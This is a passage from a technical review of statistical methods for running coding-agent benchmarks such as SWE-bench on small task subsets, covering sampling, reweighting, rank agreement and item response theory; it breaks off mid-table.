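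Nobody knows the success rates before running the agent, but a pilot can estimate them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which is about checking the outputs of language models, first draws ten items from every stratum. It then estimates each stratum's success rate as (successes + ½)/(items + 1) and allocates the remaining budget by Neyman's rule. Without this adjustment, a stratum with ten successes out of ten would appear to have no variance and would get no more items.

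Pilots are better suited to larger budgets. With 50 tasks and three strata, a pilot of ten tasks per stratum takes 30 tasks and includes twice as many hard ones as Neyman's rule would allocate. Even with the best split of the remaining 20, the standard error is 6.3 points, slightly worse than under proportional allocation without a pilot. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, uses a smaller pilot of 5 percent of each stratum and the cost-adjusted formula. For a stratum of 50 hard tasks, the pilot would contain two or three tasks, and an agent that solves 20 percent of the stratum would fail all of a three-task pilot about half the time. The formula, taken literally, would then allocate no more tasks to that stratum.

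*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), a study of computer-vision models, generally recommends proportional allocation and warns that Neyman allocation can substantially increase the variance when it relies on poor predictions. Proportional allocation is also the sensible default for 50 coding tasks. Adjusting for cost is worthwhile if the evaluator has a good estimate of how much more the hard tasks cost.

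### Reweighting an uneven subset

If a subset's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's, the unweighted share of solved tasks is a biased estimate of the benchmark score. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of models and scaffolds on 100 Verified tasks, oversampling small repositories. Django accounts for 33 of the 100 tasks, compared with 46 percent of Verified.

An agent that solves 70 percent of Django tasks and 50 percent of the rest would score 0.462 × 70 + 0.538 × 50 = 59.2 percent on Verified. Its expected score on the subset is 0.33 × 70 + 0.67 × 50 = 56.6 percent. Running more tasks in the same proportions would not remove this 2.6-point error.

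The subset can also change how two agents rank. An agent that solves 55 percent of Django tasks and 60 percent of the others would score 58.4 percent on the subset and beat the first agent, but it would score 57.7 percent on Verified and lose to it.

The weighted estimator corrects the error. Each Django task in the subset represents 231/33 = 7 tasks in Verified, and each of the others represents about 4 (269/67). Adding up the solved tasks with these weights and dividing by 500 gives 59.2 percent on average. The standard error is 4.9 points with or without the weights. A full correction would weight every repository separately, because the subset also samples the other repositories at different rates. It contains 11 of SymPy's 75 tasks but 3 of the 8 from Requests.

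Zhao and colleagues point out that their rates describe the subset and don't estimate performance on all of Verified. Their design suits someone who wants to see how agents perform across many different projects and doesn't want Django to dominate the results as it does in Verified. The design is a problem only when a reader compares its unweighted rates with a leaderboard.

### Lite and Verified Mini

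Weights can't correct for tasks that had no chance of being selected, which limits what results on the two best-known small versions of SWE-bench can show about the larger versions.

The SWE-bench team built Lite by filtering the full benchmark and then sampling 300 test tasks from what remained, plus 23 for development. The filters removed tasks if

- the issue text had fewer than 40 words, or contained images, external links or references to particular commits or other issues;
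- the developers' fix changed more than one file, had more than three separate blocks of changes, or created or deleted a file;
- the tests checked the wording of error messages.

Lite covers 11 of the 12 repositories. Its stated aim was to preserve the original range of difficulty, but it is probably easier because it has no multi-file fixes. A score on Lite estimates how well an agent handles short, self-contained repairs, and it can't be reweighted into a score on the full benchmark.

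Sources disagree about how the tasks in Verified Mini were chosen. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* and Kapoor and colleagues both call it a random subset of Verified. But the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, describes 50 "carefully selected" tasks that match the full set's difficulty, test pass rates and past performance, and need 5 gigabytes of storage instead of 130.

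The task list rules out a simple random draw. *SWE-Replay* (2026), a paper on reusing agents' earlier attempts, lists all 50 tasks, 25 from Django and 25 from Sphinx. These two projects supply 275 of Verified's 500 tasks, and only about one random draw in 100 trillion would contain tasks from those two alone. The list fits EvalScope's description much better. All but one of the Django tasks have pull-request numbers between 11790 and 12774, so they come from a short stretch of the project's history. Neighbouring versions can share most of their software environment, which probably explains much of the saving in storage.

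Half of Mini therefore comes from Sphinx, which makes up 9 percent of Verified. The ten other repositories, which hold 45 percent of Verified's tasks, don't appear in Mini. Mini was matched to Verified on past performance, so its scores resemble Verified's for agents like those used in the matching. A new agent that is unusually good or bad at, say, SymPy's algebra could score quite differently on the two, and a confidence interval computed from Mini's 50 results doesn't account for that risk. Someone with enough storage can get a safer estimate from 50 random Verified tasks, using about as many tokens.

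### Tasks that will not run

Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Epoch AI found that the 16 Verified tasks it leaves out typically need network access for their tests or have dependencies incompatible with the repository version. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then repaired the others and used all 500 for later models.

Excluding tasks usually has a small effect on the score. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9 to 59.8 percent. In the worst case, an agent that solved every other task and none of these 16 would gain 3.2 points. That is unlikely, since 11 of the 16 had each been solved in at least one leaderboard run.

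It is safest to look for broken tasks before drawing the subset. An evaluator can apply the developers' fix to each task and run the grader. If the correct solution fails, the task is unusable on that machine. Ben Sghaier and colleagues removed eight tasks this way before sampling their 50. The check needs no model and can't favour any agent. The subset then estimates the score on only the working tasks, so a report should give the number of working tasks.

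If a task breaks later, the evaluator should repeat the same check. If the developers' fix also fails, the evaluator should replace the task for every agent with the next one from the same stratum of the shuffled list. Counting broken tasks as failures instead would lower the score. With 16 such tasks, an agent that solves 60 percent of the working ones would score 58.1 percent.

### Choosing tasks after seeing results

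An evaluator who looks for defective tasks only among the failures, and drops the ones found, will raise the score. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks, and the evaluator reads the 20 failures, finds three with unfair tests and drops them. The success rate rises from 60 to 64 percent. Some of the 30 successes may have tests that accept a wrong fix, but the evaluator didn't check them.

The possible error is large on Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). This is good evidence that the benchmark has a problem. But removing only those 82 tasks would raise the score of an agent that had solved 400 of the 500 tasks and failed all 82 from 80 to 96 percent. A fair clean-up would apply the same audit to a random sample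 of all tasks, solved and unsolved.

Selecting tasks by an agent's results can also make the agent appear to improve when it hasn't. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), which compares ways to make agents check their work, first picked 30 Verified tasks evenly from three difficulty levels. It then ran the unmodified agents and adjusted the set to include both tasks with room for improvement and tasks the agents solved consistently. This is a reasonable way to build a sensitive test, but the baseline must come from separate runs, not the ones used to choose the tasks.

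The invented agent from earlier has a success rate of 60 percent, a between-task variance of 0.18 and a within-task variance of 0.06. It has a 15 percent chance (0.06/0.4) of solving a task on the second attempt if it failed the first, and a 10 percent chance (0.06/0.6) of failing the second attempt if it solved the first. If an evaluator keeps 20 tasks the agent failed and 10 it solved, the baseline is 33 percent. Rerunning the unchanged agent on these tasks would give 40 percent on average, so a new prompt with no effect would appear to add almost seven points. Rerunning the baseline on the chosen tasks removes this bias from the comparison, but neither score then estimates the success rate on the full benchmark.

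*PG-SFT* (2026), a paper on training methods for agents, reports using a partly random subset of Lite. The two base models often performed alike on a random sample, so the researchers combined 50 random tasks with others screened to separate the models more clearly, for a total of 89. They based the screening on outside evidence, not on the models under test. They also allowed up to three attempts on each screened task if earlier ones failed. They warn that the resulting scores aren't comparable with the Lite leaderboard.

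Even random draws give biased results if the evaluator can choose which one to report. Someone who draws five subsets of 50 tasks, runs the agent on each and reports the best result will overstate a 60 percent success rate by about eight points on average. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) notes that readers cannot check when researchers made such choices. Readers can check if the evaluator publishes the seed, the task list and the rule for replacements before the first run.

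## How closely do small suites reproduce the full benchmark's rankings and decisions?

Small suites reproduce the broad ranking of agents well but are unreliable at ordering agents with similar scores. Suppose two agents disagree on a fifth of the tasks in a 500-task benchmark. If their scores differ by 10 points, a random sample of 50 tasks puts the better agent ahead about 96 percent of the time. If they differ by 2 points, it does so only 63 percent of the time. Studies of small suites reach very different conclusions partly because some measure agreement across all agents, strong and weak, while others compare individual pairs.

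### Two measures of rank agreement

Most studies use a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Here are five invented agents on a full benchmark and on 20 of its tasks:

| Agent | Full score | Rank | Solved of 20 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| B | 66% | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| C | 58% | 3 | 12 | 3 |
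| D | 45% | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 30% | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rho starts from the difference dᵢ between each agent's two ranks. With m agents and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)).

A and B each move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.90.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of agents instead:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Five agents form ten pairs, and only A and B change order, so τ = 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

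Tau is easier to interpret than rho, because the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.80 therefore means 90 percent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rho is usually higher than tau on the same data, so one study's rho isn't directly comparable with another's tau.

Neither rho nor tau shows which pairs are in the wrong order. In the example, the subset picks the wrong winner. If it had swapped D and E instead, rho and tau would have been the same, but it would have picked the right winner.

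### Why a high correlation can flatter a subset

The correlation between a subset's ranking and the full benchmark's depends on how far apart the compared agents are. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used one method to choose ten questions from each of two benchmarks. The correlation (tau) was 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, and 0.43 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Yet both subsets reliably ordered models that differed by at least 6 points. Tau was probably lower on GPQA because the models' scores ranged only from 21 to 45 percent, compared with 25 to 75 percent on BIG-bench Hard.

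The subset is also part of the benchmark it is compared with, so if an agent gets lucky on a subset's 50 tasks, the same luck raises its score on the full 500. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a study of benchmark validity, allows a check on this because it compares random subsets with one another as well as with the full set.

Figures for SWE-bench Verified show the size of both effects. Liu and colleagues calculated the internal consistency of the 500 tasks, a measure called KR-20. It estimates how strongly agents' scores would correlate with their scores on another 500 tasks of the same kind. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this value, R, into the value for a tenth as many tasks:

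R₅₀ = 0.1R / (1 − 0.9R).

Scores on 50 random tasks should then correlate at about √(R₅₀/R) with scores on the 500 tasks they were drawn from, and at about √(R₅₀ × R) with scores on 500 new tasks. The first column of figures comes from Liu and colleagues, and the rest follow from these formulas.

| Agents compared | R for 500 tasks | 50 tasks with the 500 containing them | 50 tasks with 500 new ones | Two separate sets of 50 |
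|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 134 | 0.994 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Top 50 | 0.940 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Top 20 | 0.722 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Top 10 | 0.475 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

These correlations are between scores, not ranks, but the lesson is the same. A study of all 134 submissions could report a correlation of 0.97 for a subset that provides very little information about the top ten. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025 and solved between 2 and 396 tasks, a much wider range than anyone choosing an agent would consider. The overlap hardly affects the correlation for the whole field but doubles it for the top ten.

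A subset also looks more accurate than it is when researchers test it on the agents they used to choose it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a search for the 40 tasks that best reproduced the full scores. Over 24 leaderboard entries, the subset had a tau of 0.95 with the full set and needed 17 percent of the runs. It may reproduce a new agent's score less well. But the search may have added little, since any balanced subset of that size preserved most of the ranking.

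Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, avoided this problem in a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They left out one agent at a time, chose the tasks using the others' results, and compared the left-out agent's score on the subset with its full score. They then looked for the smallest subset with a rho of at least 0.95:

| Benchmark | Tasks needed | All tasks | Share |
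|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 50 | 295 | 17% |
| OSWorld2 | 52 | 63 | 83% |
| CUA-World | 26 | 143 | 18% |
| MyPCBench | 38 | 184 | 21% |

The number of tasks varies by a factor of two across suites and their share of the full benchmark by a factor of five, so a rule like "a fifth of the benchmark is enough" doesn't transfer well. Even a suite with a rho of 0.95 may not reliably rank configurations with close scores. On the 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8 percent at low reasoning effort and 91.6 percent at its highest setting, a difference smaller than the variation of about 1.8 points across five repeats of the low-effort version.

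### Fifteen tasks from each of nine benchmarks

The most encouraging result for agents comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They used task-level results for 54 models on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, counting different reasoning settings as different models. They drew the same number of random tasks from each benchmark, averaged each model's results within each benchmark and then across benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from all the tasks. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

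| Tasks per benchmark | Tasks in total | Mean rho | Lowest and highest rho | Mean tau | Pairs in the right order | Same model first | Mean change in rank | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0.790 | 0.584–0.917 | 0.634 | 82% | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.891 | 0.804–0.952 | 0.742 | 87% | 76% | 5.1 | 88% |
| 15 | 135 | 0.932 | 0.870–0.966 | 0.799 | 90% | 83% | 4.1 | 82% |
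| 20 | 180 | 0.954 | 0.915–0.978 | 0.837 | 92% | 91% | 3.3 | 76% |
| 25 | 225 | 0.967 | 0.940–0.982 | 0.863 | 93% | 96% | 2.8 | 69% |
| 30 | 270 | 0.976 | 0.957–0.988 | 0.886 | 94% | 99% | 2.4 | 63% |

With 15 tasks per benchmark, the mean rho is 0.932 and the evaluation costs 82 percent less. That saves nearly $39,000 of the over $47,000 spent on the full set of runs. But tau is 0.799, so about one pair of models in ten is still in the wrong order, or roughly 140 of the 1,431 pairs among 54 models. In one draw out of six, a different model came first.

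The ranking is based on 135 tasks in total, so 15 tasks from one coding suite would reproduce that suite's ranking much less well.

The overlap between each sample and its full benchmark also raises these correlations. The smallest benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a sample of 30 contains nearly all of it. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, a sample of 15 includes 22 percent of the tasks and a sample of 30 includes 43 percent. Only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, which probably raises the correlations further. A model that ran only on hard benchmarks has a low average in both the subset and the full data, so part of the ranking doesn't depend on which tasks are sampled.

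With five tasks per benchmark, the luck of the draw moved rho anywhere between 0.58 and 0.92. Ndzomga likewise found that random subsets vary a great deal from one seed to another, and that rankings survive a change of scaffold better than predicted scores do. Hardy and colleagues add that a subset can agree with the full ranking without that ranking being valid. (Their analysis of what else limits a ranking belongs with the errors that more tasks cannot remove.)

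### Which pairs keep their order?

Yauney and colleagues used a curve instead of a single correlation. They grouped every pair of models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in steps of half a point, and counted how often a subset put the better model ahead in each group. The subset's *minimum detectable ability difference*, or MDAD, is the smallest gap at which it did so at least 80 percent of the time.

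The MDAD is a much weaker standard than the minimum detectable difference used for paired tests, because it requires only the correct order, not statistical significance. A subset gets the order right 80 percent of the time when the gap is 0.84 standard errors, but an 80 percent chance of a significant result requires a gap of 2.80 standard errors. For two agents that disagree on 20 percent of Verified's tasks, a random subset of 50 tasks has an MDAD of about 5 points and a minimum detectable difference of 16 points.

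The study used 366 language models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and 470 on three other question-answering benchmarks. It compared four methods that use past results to choose questions with two kinds of random sampling. Each of the 50 trials used one group of models to choose the questions and another to test them.

With ten questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Some methods needed much larger gaps. On MMLU, models had to be at least 20 points apart for ten random questions to order them reliably, and 12.5 points apart for ten questions chosen by tinyBenchmarks.

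Careful selection helps when the subset is tiny, but the advantage disappears as the subset grows. At about 250 questions (200 on GPQA, which is much smaller), random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and every method's MDAD was 2 points or less. With 500 MMLU questions, tinyBenchmarks and random sampling both had an MDAD of 2. Anchor Points was the best method with ten questions but the worst with 1,000. It groups similar questions and picks one from each group. At 1,000 questions, the groups differed greatly in size, so some chosen questions represented far more of the benchmark than others.

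Separating models with similar performance requires a subset so large that choosing its tasks carefully no longer helps. This result comes from models answering questions, and the exact size at which careful selection stops helping may differ for coding agents. The selection methods could also learn from up to 300 earlier models, more than twice the number of submissions on Verified's leaderboard.

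Yauney and colleagues then looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters each. Most scored between 27 and 40 percent on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51 percent of the model pairs differed by 5 points or less. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably order the 21 percent of pairs within 2 points of each other.

The top model's rank was less likely to change because two thirds of its rivals were more than 5 points away, compared with only a third for a model in the middle. The same pattern may explain why the top model in Hardy and colleagues' study usually kept its rank while the average model moved several places.

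### Replaying the decision

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how much of a benchmark an evaluator must run to reach the decision the full benchmark would support. Using published task-level results, Huang revealed the tasks in many different orders and recorded the conclusion after every 5 percent of the benchmark.

The data include 24 leaderboard entries from SWE-bench Lite and 13 from SWE-bench Verified, all with results for at least 95 percent of the tasks. They also include 18 systems from AppWorld, which tests agents that write code to operate simulated apps, and four from the customer-service benchmark tau-bench. Huang used 500 task orders per comparison, or 2,000 for tau-bench.

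Each comparison tests whether agent A beats agent B by more than a preset margin of 0, 5 or 10 points. The full benchmark always gives a yes or no. For a partial run, the decision rule draws 200 bootstrap samples from the tasks seen so far (500 for tau-bench). The result is yes if A's lead exceeds the margin and at most 5 percent of the samples put the lead at or below the margin. The result is no if A's lead doesn't exceed the margin and at most 5 percent of the samples put the lead above the margin. Otherwise, the comparison stays unresolved.

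A second condition, the coverage rule, prevents a conclusion based on a narrow slice of the benchmark. If the evaluator has seen k of N tasks, a group with n_g tasks must have supplied at least

max{1, ⌊k × n_g/N⌋}

of them, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The groups are repositories for SWE-bench, combinations of data split and difficulty for AppWorld, and domains such as airline or retail for tau-bench. After 125 of Verified's 500 tasks, for instance, the rule requires 57 from Django and at least one from every other repository, however small.

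A budget counted as sufficient if it met all these targets:

- wrong yes answers in at most 5 percent of the cases where the full benchmark says no, and wrong no answers in at most 5 percent of the cases where it says yes;
- too little coverage behind a conclusion in at most 5 percent of cases;
- no conclusion in at most 25 percent of cases.

The last target is necessary because unresolved cases count towards the totals but never as errors. A rule that left every case unresolved would therefore have an error rate of zero.

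| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs over 5 points apart | Pairs over 10 points apart | Share needed, margin 0 | Margin 5 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 84% | 71% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 83% | 33% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 496 (median) | 77% | 69% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 (median) | 72% | 56% | over 95% | 55% | 35% |

The share of tasks required depends on how strict the rule is. If the rule allows 10 percent of bootstrap samples to be contrary instead of 5 percent, the required share for AppWorld is 10 percent at a margin of 0. If it allows only 2 percent, the share is 25 percent. With an exact McNemar test in place of the bootstrap, the shares are 25 percent for AppWorld, 35 percent for tau-bench and 95 percent for Verified.

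Comparisons on Lite get easier with a 5-point margin partly because Huang counts every pair twice, once as "does A beat B?" and once as "does B beat A?". With no margin, a nearly tied pair is hard in both directions, whereas with a 5-point margin, a pair about 5 points apart is hard in only one direction.

### Does Verified really need 90 percent of its tasks?

Much of the 90 percent figure probably comes from the coverage rule, so it doesn't necessarily show that a subset of Verified is nearly useless for decisions. Verified needed about 450 tasks and AppWorld needed 88. Close pairs alone are unlikely to explain this fivefold difference, because the share of pairs differing by more than 10 points is similar on both benchmarks (69 percent on Verified and 71 percent on AppWorld).

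Verified has one task from the web framework Flask and two from the plotting library Seaborn, according to Zhao and colleagues. Under the coverage rule, no comparison can be resolved before the Flask task has been run. If the tasks are in random order, the first quarter of the benchmark includes the Flask task 25 percent of the time, and both the Flask task and a Seaborn task only 11 percent of the time. At least 89 percent of comparisons would then stay unresolved at that point, even if one agent solved every task and the other solved none. Huang reported that 93.64 percent were unresolved after a quarter of the tasks.

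On the same assumption, the Flask task alone makes the 25 percent target impossible to reach with less than three quarters of the benchmark, even though it can change an agent's score by at most 0.2 points.

Without the coverage rule, about half of Verified would probably be enough to meet the target. Only 23 percent of the pairs are within 5 points of each other, so resolving the larger gaps should be sufficient. With 250 tasks and 15 to 20 percent disagreement, resolving a pair takes a lead of 4 to 5 points. This is a rough estimate, and a replay without the coverage rule would give a better one.

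Huang also tested a looser coverage requirement on Lite, lowering each repository's minimum by one task but never below one. With that change, 75 percent of Lite was sufficient at a margin of 0. On Verified, a subset would still have to include the Flask task to meet the looser requirement.

A subset that fails on coverage also isn't necessarily biased. Simple random draws give unbiased scores, yet 99.96 percent of those that took a quarter of the tasks on Lite and AppWorld broke the proportional rule.

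### Why Lite failed even at 95 percent

Lite's failure is due more to agents having similar scores. After 285 of its 300 tasks, 27.25 percent of comparisons were still unresolved, just above the target. In the full results, 28 percent of agent pairs are within 5 points of each other.

For Huang's purpose, the bootstrap overstates how hard these pairs are to rank, because it has no finite-population correction even though only 15 tasks are left. If two agents disagree on 19 percent of tasks, the rule requires a lead of about 12 tasks to resolve the pair. It leaves a lead of six unresolved, although the trailing agent would have to gain six tasks on the last 15 to catch up, and the two would normally disagree on only about three of those.

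Huang also tried a rule that accounts for the limited number of tasks, but it relies on a worst-case bound and met the targets only on AppWorld, at 75 percent.

After 285 tasks, it is usually clear which agent will lead on the full 300. But when agents are close, even all 300 tasks can't show which would lead on other tasks of the same kind. Liu and colleagues compared the 29 neighbouring pairs among Lite's top thirty agents on all 300 tasks and found no significant difference in any pair, so failing to separate such close agents is not a flaw specific to subsets.

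### Running the cheapest tasks first

Huang tested whether the cheapest tasks could stand in for the full benchmark on tau-bench, whose public files include costs. The cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.51 percent of the cost, but this subset failed the coverage rule every time. With a 5-point margin, the full benchmark led to a yes in five comparisons, and the subset wrongly led to a no in four of them. With a 10-point margin, the full benchmark led to a yes in two comparisons, and the subset was wrong in both.

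The error rates are rough because the test has only four agents and six pairs, and this version of the rule could not leave a comparison unresolved. Still, there is good reason to expect bias, because Huang sorted the tasks by what the tested agent itself had spent on them. An attempt can be cheap because the task was easy or because the agent gave up early, so sorting by cost can select tasks by their outcome. The cheap tasks may also come mostly from one domain. Stratifying the tasks by expected cost saves money without this bias.

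### Broad order and close pairs

The optimistic and pessimistic studies are consistent once we account for the score gap between agents. The next table gives the chance that a random subset of a 500-task benchmark ranks two agents in the same order as the full benchmark. It assumes that the two agents' results differ on 20 percent of the tasks, uses the normal approximation and counts a tie as half right.

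| Gap on the full benchmark | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 250 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55% | 57% | 60% | 69% |
| 2 points | 59% | 63% | 69% | 84% |
| 5 points | 72% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 points | 88% | 96% | 99% | over 99% |
| 15 points | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

On a leaderboard that mixes old and new agents, most pairs of agents fall in the lower rows, so the rank correlation is high even with 50 tasks. A comparison between this week's version of an agent and last week's usually falls in the top two rows, where a 50-task result is little better than a guess.

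A wrong ranking matters more for some decisions than for others. Someone who picks the worse of two agents loses only the gap between their scores. With 50 tasks and a 2-point gap, this happens 37 percent of the time, so the average loss is 0.7 points. The average loss peaks at about one point, for gaps of 4 to 5 points, and then falls because the suite rarely misorders agents that are further apart. Fifty tasks are therefore often enough to choose between two agents that cost the same, but not for a developer who wants to build up an improvement from many 1-point gains, because almost half of the choices between versions would be wrong.

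## Can past results show which tasks are worth running?

Past results show fairly well which tasks can be dropped when the goal is to rank agents. Tasks that nearly all earlier agents solved, or nearly all failed, hardly affect the ranking, and dropping them saves about half the attempts. Past results are much less reliable for predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark, especially when that agent is stronger than the earlier ones.

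### Ability, difficulty and information

Exam designers use item response theory to place test-takers and questions on a common scale. Applied to coding, it gives each agent i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty βⱼ. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

P(agent i solves task j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. An agent has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance is 73 percent if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 27 percent if it is one unit lower. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by looking for the values that best explain the passes and failures in a results matrix.

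The curve also determines how much one attempt contributes to an estimate of ability. This quantity, the Fisher information, is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the outcome. The slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so the information is p(1 − p) as well. It peaks when the agent has an even chance:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Tasks needed to match one at 50% |
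|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.0 |
| 1 or −1 | 73% or 27% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 or −2 | 88% or 12% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 or −3 | 95% or 5% | 0.045 | 5.5 |

The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With 25 tasks at even odds it is 0.40 units. With 25 tasks that the agent solves 95 percent of the time, it is 0.94. (The sum assumes that results are independent once ability is known, so 25 tasks from one repository are worth less.)

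In this formula, p is the chance that the agent under test solves the task. An evaluator who hasn't run that agent has to use the task pass rate, the share of past agents that solved the task, which can be very different. A task that half of last year's agents solved is informative about an agent of last year's typical ability, but it gives less than a fifth as much information about an agent three units stronger.

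A faulty task can also have a pass rate of 50 percent. If its test passes or fails at random, about half of all agents will pass, whatever their ability. The two-parameter version of the theory allows for this by multiplying θᵢ − βⱼ by a discrimination parameter aⱼ, which is near zero for such a task. The information becomes aⱼ²p(1 − p), so a task needs both suitable difficulty and high discrimination to be informative.

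### Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks

Researchers first used past results to choose test questions for language models that answer questions. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) found many pairs of questions where models that were confident of the right answer to one were also confident of the right answer to the other, which makes running both largely redundant. The method groups questions by these correlations, keeps the most central question in each group and weights it by the group's size. On six text-classification datasets, 1 to 30 of these anchor points ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt better than random questions did. The method needs the model's confidence in each answer, which a coding agent's pass or fail result doesn't provide.

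Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, grouped questions by right and wrong answers instead, or by their parameters in item response theory. They also used the theory to fill in the questions that a new model had not answered:

estimated score = (tasks solved + sum of predicted chances on the tasks not run) / N.

Suppose an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks from a benchmark of 500, and the fitted curve predicts an average chance of 55 percent on the other 450. The estimated score on the full benchmark is (30 + 0.55 × 450)/500, or 55.5 percent. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 exam questions, the best method tested had an average error of about 2 points. But in the example, nine tenths of the results are predicted, so the estimate is only as accurate as the fitted curve.

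### Why predictions fail for stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Every method learned from some of the models and then estimated the scores of the others from a small number of questions. In one test, a random 75 percent of the models served for learning. In a harder test, the methods learned from the weakest half and had to estimate the scores of the top 30 percent. Average errors, in percentage points, were:

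| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 100 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined method | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

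For similar models, choosing 50 questions at random and applying a regression did better than most methods that choose questions carefully. The regression, fitted to past models' results, predicts the full score from those 50 questions, and it reduced the error by 37 percent on average. Zhang and colleagues write that random sampling with twice as many questions outperforms every method, but in their own averages, regression on 50 questions had a smaller error (2.9 points) than a plain average over 100 (3.3 points).

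For stronger models, the same regression's error was about three times that of the plain average, because it had been fitted only to weak models. Adding questions barely helped, and the error was still 11.1 points with 200. People evaluating a new coding agent usually have this problem, since new agents tend to be better than the ones in the results matrix.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) avoids most of the danger because it uses predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard draw:

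estimate = subset score + (N − n)/N × (average prediction for tasks not run − average prediction for tasks run).

Suppose again that an agent solves 60 percent of 50 random tasks out of 500. Past results predict that it should solve 58 percent of the tasks it ran and 54 percent of the others. This means the tasks it ran were about 4 points easier than the others. The others make up 90 percent of the suite, so the estimate falls by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, to 56.4 percent. If the predictions are too low by the same amount for both groups, the error cancels.

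This safety limits the gain. For stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its error was only 12.6 percent lower on average. Its variance falls by at most ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results. With 50 of 500 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 23 percent, equivalent to running about 15 more tasks. An evaluator who already has a results matrix gets this gain at no extra cost, but building one would cost far more than running 15 more tasks.

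Newer prediction methods improve on these figures. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) got smaller errors, except in "very data-poor settings", by using a regression that can fit curves and a rule that picks informative questions with little overlap. A coding benchmark with 30 past agents is probably one of those settings. The method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does not need every past model to have answered the same questions.

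### Keeping the tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga aimed only to rank agents correctly, not to predict their scores. The method keeps every task that between 30 and 70 percent of past agents solved. The information a task provides stays above half its maximum for pass rates from about 15 to 85 percent, so this range is narrower than the theory requires. Ndzomga chose the narrower range in advance, aiming to remove about half the tasks.

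The data cover eight agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, and the seven suites from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have 13 to 38 agents each, in two scaffolds. Ndzomga never used the results of the agents under test to select tasks, and held out agents in five ways. The next table shows how well subsets reproduced the ranking (Spearman's rho) and the scores (R²). R² is 1 for perfect score predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score.

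| Agents held out | Rho, average of methods | R², average of methods | Rho, best method | R², best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
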